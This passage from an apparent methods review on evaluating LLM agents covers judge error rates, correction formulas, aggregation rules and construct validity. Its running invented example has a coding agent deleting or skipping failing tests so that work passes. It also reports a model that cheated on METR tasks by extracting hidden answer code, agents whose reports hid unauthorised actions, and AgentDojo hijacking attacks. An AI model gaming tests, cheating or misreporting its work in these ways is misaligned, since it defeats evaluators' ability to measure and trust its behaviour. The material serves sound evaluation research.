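A second audit, of 300 matched cases, is better evidence. The scorer found that a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt, while the reference labels gave an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other contrasts had the same direction under the scorer and the reference labels. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the audit shows that the two evaluators disagree by different amounts under different prompts, but not which of them is right.

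Crayton's scorer used fixed rules for clear answers and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. If one condition produces more ambiguous answers, the language model scores more of its answers, and error rates can differ between the conditions even if each part of the scorer is equally accurate in both.

### A judge that counted corrections as mistakes

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-scored an experiment whose main result came largely from its evaluator. In the experiment, a planner agent, a booking agent and an advisor agent worked together on a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and told it to include that destination in every update. In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In the other, called Full-Broadcast, each agent received everything the other two wrote.

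A language model, the contradiction judge, compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that any statement in the output contradicted. The average share of flagged facts was 28.9% without messages and 55.4% with broadcasting, a difference of 26.5 points. Rodrigues had interpreted the increase as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to its teammates.

But the judge also flagged sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona," in which the agent has caught the error. For the re-scoring, Rodrigues fixed an analysis plan in advance and had three language models from different companies label the saved outputs. For each fact, the models recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to someone else, gave the correct value, or didn't mention the fact.

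| What counts as an error | Effect of broadcasting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, original judge | +26.5 points | +22.5 to +30.5 |
| Any wrong value, asserted or attributed, new judges | +20.0 points | +15.2 to +24.7 |
| Only wrong values asserted as the output's own | −2.1 points | −4.6 to +0.4 |

Under broadcasting, the planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the scored outputs. In 49 of these, a majority of the new judges attributed the wrong destination to another source, and in the remaining one, a majority found the correct destination.

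The error followed the treatment because agents can report a teammate's mistake only if they have seen it, and broadcasting shows it to them. Rodrigues calculated how large the resulting false effect could be. The planner and the advisor write 5 of every 8 scored outputs, and the wrong destination affects 2 of the 6 facts (the city and its airport). If all those outputs reported the booking agent's mistake and none adopted it, the score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 points. According to the labels, such reports actually contributed 20.4 points. Two other conditions, in which agents exchanged only summaries, raised the share of attributed errors by less than 2 points.

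This explanation of the original result is convincing, but the claim that broadcasting spreads no errors has weaker support. The re-scored comparison had only 10 trials with broadcasting, the agents' prompts asked them to point out conflicts, and no human has yet checked the labels. In a later experiment with 40 trials per arm, the effect on asserted errors was −5.1 points when both judges had to label an error as asserted and +1.6 points when one judge was enough. Broadcasting may therefore spread some errors, but the effect would be far smaller than the original 26.5 points.

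An earlier preprint by Rodrigues made the same contamination claim from different runs. Those runs saved only the judge's summaries, not the agents' outputs, so nobody can re-score them, and Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim. Saving the full outputs takes little effort and makes re-scoring possible.

### Errors that depend on what the agent did

An evaluator's error rates can differ between conditions even if it doesn't know the condition and treats both arms the same way. Suppose it catches 90% of deletions in short transcripts and 30% in long ones, in either arm. Suppose also that all the silent transcripts are short, but the notice lengthens transcripts so that two-thirds of those with a deletion are long. The evaluator's sensitivity is then 0.90 in silence and 0.50 with the notice, the same figures as before.

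Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, analyse errors of this kind. They consider a common shortcut in which researchers measure a judge's error rates once, on one set of hand-labelled runs, and use them to correct the results of every agent. If the measured rates are *s*₀ and *f*₀ but the true rates for a particular agent are *s* and *f*, the corrected figure misses the true rate *p* by

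$$\frac{p\,(s - s_0) + (1-p)\,(f - f_0)}{s_0 - f_0}$$

Applying the silent arm's error rates to the invented notice arm gives an error of (0.2 × −0.40 + 0.8 × −0.025)/0.85, or about −12 points. The researchers would conclude that the agent deleted the test in 8% of notice runs rather than 20%, so the correction would make the false effect slightly larger.

Researchers can make a better correction if people have labelled both successes and failures among the runs of each type (short or long, for example) and the judge does better than chance on each type. They can then correct each type separately and average the results. This assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the run's recorded features and whether it really succeeded.

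If some types of run have no usable labels, researchers can report only a range for the overall rate. The true rate among those runs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so if they make up 20% of an arm, the arm's overall rate has a 20-point range. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and the true rate was 52.5%. Assuming the judge was as accurate on long runs as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is outside the range. The difference between two arms with 20-point ranges would have a 40-point range.

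Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge doesn't always help, because on runs that the judge usually gets wrong, the vote is wrong even more often. A panel of three different judges can in theory replace human labels, but only if their errors are independent among runs of the same type with the same true outcome. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, researchers again get only a range of possible values, and they need outside evidence about how strongly the errors are correlated.

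Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit instead. A model predicts the true label of every run from the judge's verdict and the run's features, and people label a random sample to correct the predictions:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i) \right]$$

Here *m*ᵢ is the prediction for run *i*, *Y*ᵢ is the human label, *R*ᵢ is 1 if someone labelled the run and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ is the chance that the sample includes run *i*. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as no prediction uses its own run's human label.

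The tests of this method are mostly simulations. With four partly synthetic agents, the shortcut was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions, whereas the audited estimates had average errors below 0.3 points. In another simulation with 48 types of run, correcting each type separately gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of the runs reduced the error to about 2 points. The real data come from an earlier analysis of web agents that the researchers didn't repeat. In that analysis, the sensitivity of three judges fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of runs to 0.18–0.48 on the longest. The simulations show how badly the shortcut can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails in practice.

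### Why a consistent judge can still miss the behaviour

Researchers often check a judge by making cosmetic changes to a text and seeing whether its verdict stays the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the verdict changes when it should, and reports the two results together as a validity profile. Invariance, *S*, is how often the verdict stays the same after edits that shouldn't change it, and construct sensitivity, *R*, is how often it changes after edits that should change it. A judge that always gives the same answer scores *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, so a high *S* alone doesn't show that a judge responds to the changes that matter.

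The researchers tested seven language models on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim go further. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319. *S* is high partly because the researchers set each model's cut-off to keep *S* at or above 0.90, so the low *R* is more informative. Even the best model missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict.

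The models noticed removed hedges, such as "may improve" changed to "improves", least often, at 21%. They noticed 45% of edits that widened a claim from some cases to all. This suggests that models can be poor at judging how strong a claim is, which matters if the notice makes an agent describe its deletions more mildly. But scientific claims differ from coding agents' summaries, so evaluators should run both tests on their own material. For the invented study, they could check that the verdict stays the same when they reword an account of a deletion more mildly, and changes when they replace it with an account of an honest repair.

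### Hiding the condition, and when that fails

Evaluators should score the runs without knowing which arm they came from. Researchers should remove the notice, the prompt, and any file or folder names that identify the condition, and mix the two arms in random order. This precaution is as necessary for language models as for people. In an experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the label naming a text's author shifted the judges' scores on every measure, while the actual source had no detectable effect.

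Hiding the condition from the evaluator prevents only the errors that come from knowing it. Rodrigues's original judge received six facts and a single output, with no mention of broadcasting, but its errors still varied with the treatment.

Blinding also fails if the transcript reveals the condition. For example, an agent that has read the notice may write "since my actions are logged". *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes two less obvious cases in an audit of agents' reports. One intervention gave the reports distinctive fields, and another visibly reduced the quality of some reports, so the annotator could have guessed which ones had received an intervention.

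Researchers can remove phrases that reveal a run's condition, although this may remove evidence the evaluator needs. They can also ask graders to guess the condition after scoring each run. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

It is usually better to base the score on something the agent's wording can't affect. In the invented study, a program could compare the test files before and after each run, which would catch every deleted file however the agent described it. The program would miss an agent that left the file in place but marked the test to be skipped, so differential error would return if the notice made the agent skip tests instead of deleting them.

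### Labelling a sample from each arm

Because blinding isn't enough, researchers also need to measure the evaluator's error rates in each arm. The simplest method is to have people label a random sample of runs from each arm without seeing the condition or the evaluator's verdict. These labelers need better evidence than the evaluator had, such as the record of file changes, because a mildly worded summary could mislead them too.

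The audit by Fayyazi and colleagues is a useful example. They tested whether a language-model judge made different mistakes about agents' reports under different interventions, and they fixed the audit's design before drawing the sample. The sample contained 235 reports from five groups, including reports with and without each of two interventions. They shuffled the reports and showed the annotator the task, the log of the agent's actions and the report, but not the model, the condition, the judge's label or the text of the intervention. They asked whether the report stated that the agent had carried out the unauthorised action and whether anything in it contradicted the log, rather than asking for an overall verdict. The main weakness is that the only annotator was itself a language model.

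Fayyazi and colleagues sampled each group by the judge's verdict, taking up to 30 reports labelled candid, 15 labelled false and 15 labelled as leaving out the action. Sampling this way ensures that the audit includes enough of the rarer verdicts, but researchers must then weight the results by how common each verdict was. In the invented notice arm, 12% of runs are flagged. A deletion occurs in 83% of the flagged runs and 11% of the rest, so the true rate is 0.12 × 83% + 0.88 × 11%, or 20%.

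Auditing only the flagged runs would have missed the problem. In both arms, slightly more than 80% of flagged runs contain a real deletion. The arms differ mainly in their unflagged runs, of which 3% contain a missed deletion in the silence arm and 11% in the notice arm.

An audit that concentrates on difficult cases helps find mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Crayton's scorer had an F1 (a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1) of 0.67 in an audit with extra difficult cases and 0.92 in the balanced one.

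### Correcting the rates and the interval

Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

In the invented study, correcting each arm with its own error rates gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20% in silence and (0.12 − 0.025)/0.475 = 20% with the notice, so the false effect disappears. Combining the labels from both arms would instead give *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.0375, and the corrected rates would be 27.5% and 12.5%. The apparent effect would grow from −10 to −15 points.

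*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure when comparing two models on exam questions. In biology, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates produced a clearly negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating *s* − *f* separately for each model before sharing any error rates. The interval for the gap between the two models' values must include zero to justify sharing, but that is not sufficient, because a small audit can easily miss a real gap.

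The corrected interval must also allow for uncertainty in the error rates, which come from a limited number of labels. If the labelled runs are separate from the main sample, the variance of the corrected rate in each arm is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed rate}) + p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + (1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{(s-f)^2}$$

Suppose people label 100 extra runs per arm in the invented study, and about 20 in each arm contain a deletion. The 95% interval for the corrected difference is then about −14 to +14 points, compared with about −14 to −6 before the correction. Most of the extra width comes from the notice arm, where *s* − *f* is less than half and only about 20 deletions are available to estimate the sensitivity.

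The Rogan–Gladen correction makes poor use of so few labels. Comparing only the 200 human labels, without the evaluator's verdicts, would give an interval of about ±11 points. Combining those labels with the evaluator's verdicts on all the runs, as in the random audit that Ameur and colleagues recommend, would give about ±8 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula is most useful when researchers already have reliable estimates of the evaluator's error rates in both conditions.

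Crayton had the same difficulty with real data. For one contrast, the difference was +11.3 points using the scorer and +7.0 using direct labels for the same cases. Correcting each arm with error rates from 48 labelled answers gave +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

Researchers can also calculate the interval by simulation, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new sample of 82 papers with replacement. They also drew new values for the model's sensitivity and specificity, with a spread that reflected the size of the labelled sample, and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For agents, researchers would resample whole tasks, to keep repeated runs of a task together, and draw the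 error rates separately for each arm.

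## Combining scores into one difference

Even when every run has the right score, researchers still need a rule for turning scores from many runs and tasks into one number. This rule is called aggregation. Two aggregation rules can give different results for the same condition pair without either being wrong, because they summarise the pair differently.

### Task weights

Suppose the invented study draws its tasks from two families, with 300 runs per arm in each. The agent deletes the failing test at these rates:

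| | Notice | Silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| Family B | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| Average, equal weights | 12% | 22% | −10 points |
| Average, 10% A and 90% B | 13.6% | 15.6% | −2 points |

Both averages give the two arms the same task mix, so confounding doesn't explain why the averages differ. The −10 applies to a pool split evenly between the families. A company whose projects mostly resemble family B should expect a difference closer to −2.

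In general, if *w*ₓ is the weight of family *x* and *d*ₓ is the difference within it, the combined difference is

$$\Delta = \sum_x w_x d_x$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so Δ always lies between the smallest and largest family differences. No choice of weights could make the notice look harmful here. Changing the weights can reverse the direction of a result only if some family differences are positive and others are negative.

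The weights also affect precision. With equal weights, the 95% interval is about −14 to −6 points. With 90% of the weight on family B, which supplied only half of the runs, the interval is about −7 to +3, so the same data no longer show a clear effect.

Researchers often combine scores using weights that nobody chose. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ranks agents by the share of tasks they solve, so repositories with more tasks count for more. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* recalculated the scores of 134 submissions with equal weight for each repository. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points, and the leader changed. The new leader had originally scored 78.8%, just behind two submissions tied at 79.2%. With equal weights, it scored 78.0%, while one of the former leaders fell to 76.8%.

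But the intervals around those last two scores are each about 15 points wide and overlap almost completely. Of the 45 pairs among the original top ten, 5 had a clear winner whatever the weights, 1 was sensitive to the weights, and 39 were too close or too uncertain to call. Intervals that accounted for all 45 comparisons at once did not separate any pair. The new leader's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it is a better agent.

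### When the order reverses

Binette and Reiter define a rank reversal as an evaluation placing the worse of two models first. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B answered 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones correctly, while Mistral 7B scored 80% and 45%. Llama ranks first if easy questions have more than 9/17 (about 53%) of the weight. At equal weights, Mistral leads by half a percentage point, but moving 3 percentage points of weight from hard to easy questions would put Llama first. Reporting how large a shift in weights would reverse the order is a useful check on any close result.

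Neither order is wrong until someone states which mix of questions matters. The order can also reverse after the rule for combining scores is fixed, especially if the result depends on a few extreme values. Binette and Reiter trained a linear model and a decision tree on samples of 2,000 Californian census districts to predict house prices. The linear model's mean squared error over all the districts was on average about seven times the decision tree's. Yet cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held out from its training sample, picked the worse model in 75% of 50,000 simulations.

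The cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right on average. They failed in most individual samples because the linear model made enormous errors on a few unusual districts that a sample could easily miss. Comparing agents by their average cost could fail in the same way if a few runs are extremely expensive.

Researchers must also choose weights when each run has several scores. *RubricAtlas* (2026) evaluates AI agents that write research reports, using two tiers of criteria, called consensus and differentiating. Claude came first under all five weightings that kept both tiers and when only the differentiating criteria counted, but GLM came first when only the consensus criteria counted. Claude's lead is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, as long as the differentiating criteria have some influence.

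Combining success with cost works similarly. In customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led four systems on success alone. The leaderboard analysis then subtracted a penalty for each dollar an agent spent per run. When the penalty exceeded about 5 percentage points of success per dollar, o4-mini took the lead.

### Repeated attempts

Some evaluations give an agent several attempts at each task and record whether the behaviour occurs at least once. If every attempt has the same probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in *k* attempts is

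$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Applying this to the invented rates of 12% and 22% gives:

| Attempts per task | Notice | Silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 22% | −10 points |
| 5 | 47% | 71% | −24 points |
| 10 | 72% | 92% | −20 points |
| 50 | 99.8% | 100.0% | −0.2 points |

The difference first grows and then nearly vanishes, although the agent's behaviour on each attempt never changes. At fifty attempts, the expected number of deletions per task is 6 with the notice and 11 without it, but a reader who saw only the difference in at-least-once scores could conclude that the notice is useless. Counting deletions is better for measuring total damage, while the at-least-once score is more relevant if a single deletion would be a disaster.

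The number of attempts must be the same in both arms. With ten attempts under the notice and five in silence, the shares are 72% and 71%, and the notice appears to make deletions slightly *more* likely. The numbers of attempts could differ by accident if the researchers gave both arms the same token budget and each silent run used twice as many tokens.

The calculation becomes more complicated when tasks differ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which analyses repeated attempts at solving problems, gives each problem its own probability *p*ᵢ and averages at the end:

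$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - E\left[(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Calculating the at-least-once score from the average rate instead overstates it. With families A and B in equal numbers, ten attempts give 71.5% with the notice and 87.5% in silence, a difference of −16 points, whereas the average rates would give −20. If the agent always deletes the test on some tasks and never on the rest, the at-least-once scores stay at 12% and 22% however many attempts it gets. Researchers therefore need the rate on each task to predict how more attempts would change the scores.

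Allowing more attempts can change scores considerably. On tau2-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised the scores of comparable systems by 17.7 to 20.4 points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that such scores have high variance and give unstable rankings, particularly when *k*, the number of attempts the score allows, is close to the total number made. If an agent makes ten attempts and the researchers report only whether any succeeded, each task provides one yes or no, and one lucky attempt counts as much as ten successes.

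### Many runs on a few tasks

Repeated runs on one task are not as informative as runs on separate tasks. They form a cluster, because they share whatever makes that task unusual. Suppose the researchers draw *J* tasks at random and run each one *m* times per arm. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac{1}{J}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{W}{m}\right]$$

where δᵢ is the notice's true effect on task *i*, and *W* is the average variance of a notice run plus that of a silent run on the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. If the pool contains families A and B in equal numbers, δᵢ is either −20 points or 0, so its variance is 0.01, and *W* is about 0.27. The invented study's 600 runs per arm could then give quite different standard errors:

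| Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 50 | 3.6 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | 2.9 points |

Even unlimited runs on 12 tasks would estimate the difference across the pool less precisely than one run per arm on each of 600 tasks. If the claim concerns only the 12 tasks in the study, the first term disappears and unlimited runs would give the difference exactly. The right interval therefore depends on which tasks the estimand covers.

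To estimate the uncertainty in the difference across a wider pool of tasks, researchers should resample whole tasks, because resampling individual runs would treat 50 runs on one task as 50 separate tasks.

### Runs that flip between arms

When each task has one run per arm, researchers can count the tasks on which the outcome changed. It is tempting to treat this count as the number of tasks that the notice affected. Suppose each of 600 tasks has a 12% chance of a deletion with the notice and 22% without it, and the runs are independent. The expected results are:

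| | Deletion in silence | No deletion in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with the notice | 16 | 56 |
| No deletion with the notice | 116 | 412 |

On 56 tasks, the agent deletes the test only with the notice, and on 116, only without the notice. Subtracting 116 from 56 gives −60 out of 600, which is the correct difference of −10 percentage points. The notice lowered the chance of a deletion on every task, so the 56 deletions that occurred only with the notice came from chance and don't show that it backfired.

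The number of flips also depends on how the two runs in a pair are linked. Zhang considers a task on which the agent succeeds half the time with or without the tool, so the tool has no average effect. The chance that the agent succeeds without the tool and fails with it is 25% if the runs are independent, 0% if they always have the same outcome, and 50% if they always have opposite outcomes.

Running each task a few times doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang's counterexample, both arms succeed half the time on every task. Researchers run each arm three times per task, independently, and count the tasks on which the treated arm had fewer successes. The arms tie with probability 20/64, so by symmetry the treated arm does worse with probability 22/64, or about 34%. Adding tasks makes the estimate converge on 34%, although the true share of tasks made worse is zero. With 100 runs per arm on each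 task, the estimate would be even higher, about 47%, because ties become rarer.

Zhang suggests calculating an interval for each task's effect, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain their true effects. Researchers can then report the share of tasks that the treatment clearly made worse and the share that it may have made worse. The true share for the evaluated tasks lies between these two figures. With only a few runs per task, the range will probably be too wide to be useful, but it will reflect the uncertainty in the results. Alternatively, researchers can use a statistical model of how effects vary between tasks and state its assumptions. Zhang's review found no study that reported either share.

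### How to count a run that cheated

Sometimes a single decision about how to count certain runs changes the whole result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

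| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top row covers tasks the model can complete within the rules, and the bottom row covers tasks it can pass by any means. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is fixed. Treating the runs as missing left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the enormous interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

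This result concerns one model, so it isn't a contrast between two conditions. The invented study shows how the same choice affects one. Suppose the outcome is now whether the tests pass at the end. The agent repairs the code honestly in half of the runs in each arm, and otherwise gets the tests to pass only by deleting the failing one:

| Deletion counts as | Notice | Silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
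| Failure | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Missing data | 57% | 64% | −7 points |
| Success | 62% | 72% | −10 points |

Leaving out the deletions makes the notice appear to hinder honest work, although the agent repairs the code equally often in both arms. Leaving out unfinished runs can cause the same bias. Counting deletions as failures gives the correct comparison of honest repair rates, and the report should list deletions in their own row.

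### A census of published results

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined whether published conclusions still hold when the rule changes. From a fixed version of Inspect Evals, a large community collection of AI evaluations, they selected 124 evaluations using eligibility criteria that didn't depend on any results. For each one, they tried to reconstruct a published claim from the saved evidence, without rerunning any model, since that would produce new data.

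Only 14 of the 124 evaluations had enough evidence. Of the 103 that failed in the main group, 47 had source code or results that Qin and Tong couldn't reliably match to the original claim, 35 lacked saved outputs for a common set of systems, and 9 lacked the decisions of a language-model judge. The other 12 had various problems, such as no stated rule for missing results. In a separate random sample of ten, 7 more evaluations failed. These failures show only that the public evidence was incomplete, so the evaluations may still have been good and the claims true.

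Where the evidence was sufficient, Qin and Tong recalculated the result under every rule they considered acceptable, then added rules whose relevance they considered disputed. They checked separately whether the winner, the full order and each pairwise comparison stayed the same. Their audit of AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent, illustrates why this separation helps. Lower rates are better:

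| Rule for the attack success rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Only runs that completed the user's task (disputed) | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst group of tasks (disputed) | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Claude ranks first under every rule, but the order of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini depends on the rule. The second row is questionable because each model's own behaviour determines which of its runs count.

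AgentDojo was one of three audits that Qin and Tong chose deliberately. In all three, the winner stayed the same when they added the disputed rules, and 13 of the 15 pairwise comparisons that had been stable remained so. In the random sample, by contrast, three evaluations had enough evidence, and none of their winners or pairwise comparisons stayed the same across the acceptable rules, even without the disputed ones.

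One of these three compared two agents on 34 office tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on partial credit, with 36% against 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, but Sonnet fully completed more tasks, with five (15%) against four (12%). One more completed task for Haiku would have removed Sonnet's lead.

Another paper compared two evaluations of GPT-4o on the same 23 reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary average was higher in the original evaluation (22.8% against 22.1%), but its adjusted harmonic mean was higher in a later reproduction (7.9% against 6.0%). A harmonic mean penalises very low scores heavily. For example, scores of 40% and 2% have an ordinary average of 21% but a harmonic mean of about 4%.

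These audits can't show how often a change of rule overturns a result. Three random cases are too few, and Qin and Tong sometimes knew the outcomes when they decided which rules to accept. Whether a result counts as stable also depends on how many rules they considered. In one of the deliberate audits, which compared three search methods, the same method won under all five selected measures, but when they tried 25 measures, each method won at least once. Adding rules can only remove stable conclusions, so a claim that a result holds under every rule means little unless the rules are listed.

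Qin and Tong also give an example from a separate dataset of 217 records of agent runs. The original analysis treated certain predictions differently on the two sides of the comparison and found an effect of about −40 points. The effect was zero when those predictions were kept on both sides, and also when they were excluded from both.

### Choosing and reporting the rule

Researchers should choose how to combine the scores before they see them, because otherwise they could try several rules and report the most striking result. Their plan should state the task weights, the number of attempts, how they will handle cheating and unfinished runs, and whether the claim covers only the tested tasks or a wider pool.

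Publishing the rule early is a risk for public rankings, because developers can train for it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compared four ways of combining scores and found that the risk is greatest for models already near the top, which may need to improve on only a few tasks to change their rank. This matters less in a study like the invented one, where nobody is training the agent to produce a particular contrast.

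The report should also include the results for each task, with the number of runs in each arm. Readers can then apply their own weights, and a company can weight the tasks to match its own mix of projects.

Finally, researchers should recalculate the result under the other rules they consider defensible. *FinTrace* (2026) did this for a ranking of 13 models on financial tasks. It left out each of nine measures in turn, gave equal weight to the automatic and model-judged scores, and replaced the mean with the median. The ranking did not change when five of the nine measures were left out individually. Using the median kept the same top five models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the original, which corresponds to one swapped pair out of 78.

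A defensible alternative must answer the same question. Qin and Tong refused to treat toxicity, sentiment and regard scores as three versions of one result because they measure different things. The rule that gave the notice arm ten attempts and the silent arm five isn't a defensible alternative either, because it changes the comparison.

In the invented study, the estimated deletion rate is lower with the notice under any weights that include family A, and for any equal number of attempts, but the size of the reduction depends on the rule. In family B, the estimated difference is zero, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +6 points, so a company with only family B projects can't rule out a small increase.

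## Whether the conditions and scores mean what is claimed

Suppose the invented study passes every check so far, and the notice really does lower the deletion rate from 22% to 12%. Most readers will remember the result as "being watched makes the agent more honest". For that sentence to be true, the notice has to stand for being watched, and deleting a failing test has to stand for dishonesty. Construct validity is the degree to which a condition or score stands for the concept named in the claim. Correctly estimating the 10-point drop doesn't guarantee construct validity for either the notice or the deletion rate.

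Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, illustrate both problems with an imaginary trial. A court sends half of the people it has called for jury duty a plain reminder postcard, and the other half a postcard that threatens fines or prison. Turnout is 10% higher with the threat, and the researchers conclude that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. But the threatening postcard also has more text, so its length could be what worked. And if the court counts a legally excused absence as turnout, the threat may have produced excuses instead of jurors. In simplified form, the trial's variables are

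$$A = \alpha \text{ and } \theta_\alpha \qquad\qquad B = \beta \text{ or } \theta_\beta$$

Here *A* is the postcard, α is the threat and θ_α is everything else that comes with it. *B* is recorded turnout, which can mean a juror who came (β) or an excuse (θ_β). A larger trial can't separate α from θ_α, because everyone who gets the threat also gets the longer text.

### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

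Psychologists have argued about construct validity since the 1950s, because they test for things nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts of it and asks which one suits tests of language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a concept gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other concepts and to observable behaviour. Reasoning scores, for example, should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. A test is valid to the extent that its results fit the network. If they don't fit, the test or the network may be wrong, and the results alone can't show which.

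Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. Researchers need evidence for each step from the score to its interpretation and use. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the score as part of validity.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of validity is the most demanding. It requires that the concept exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Even strong correlations can't establish this.

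Freiesleben discusses capabilities, but the same accounts can be applied to claims about how a model behaves:

| Account | "This model schemes" | "This model is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores rise when a covert act would succeed, agree with other tests of concealment, and are unrelated to mere confusion | Good scores go with good scores on other safety tests and with fewer incidents in use |
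| Messick and Kane | Evidence supports each step from the flagged runs to a conclusion about the model, and to any decision based on it | Evidence supports releasing the model to particular users for particular tasks |
| Borsboom | Something inside the model amounts to a covert plan, and changing it changes the score | Safety is a real property of the model, and it causes the score |

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for capabilities. Borsboom's account would require proof that something like reasoning exists inside a language model, and researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition. Messick and Kane's account offers little help in deciding what a concept means. The same reasons seem to apply to scheming. Safety seems different because it depends on who uses a model and for what. Probably no single property inside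 the model causes all its safety scores, so Messick and Kane's account seems a better fit.

Cronbach and Meehl's account also leads to practical tests. In *Position*, a paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes, programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They used examples in which the model said something false without trying to deceive, because it was being sarcastic, answering as a medieval peasant or translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive. A probe that can't distinguish deception from sarcasm has failed part of its network, however many real lies it detects.

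### Prompts that change several beliefs at once

An agent that reads the logging notice may believe that its actions are logged, but it may also infer that someone cares about the project, that the tests matter, or that the whole task is an exam. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described the same problem in survey experiments. If researchers tell people that an imaginary country is a democracy, some will also assume that it is rich, and that assumption may affect their answers. A comparison has *information equivalence* when its two versions lead people to different beliefs about the named factor, but not about anything else that could affect the outcome.

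One way to check is to add a placebo condition, which contains the suspected side effect without the named cause. In the invented study, the researchers add a third arm of 600 runs, whose prompt has a sentence that says only that the tests matter:

| Prompt | Deletion rate |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22% |
| "The tests in this project matter" | 13% |
| Logging notice | 12% |

The sentence about tests doesn't mention logging, yet it lowers the rate by 9 points. That leaves only 1 point of the 10-point drop to attribute to being logged. This remaining difference could easily be zero, since its 95% interval is about −5 to +3 points.

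This subtraction assumes that the notice and the placebo sentence have the same effect on how important the agent thinks the tests are. If the notice has no such effect, logging may be responsible for all 10 points, and the two sentences just happen to have effects of similar size. The researchers could check this by asking copies of the agent in each arm how important the tests are. They could also put the placebo sentence in both arms and vary only the notice. However, this would measure the effect of logging on an agent that already has a reason to be careful, and a second reason may add little to the first.

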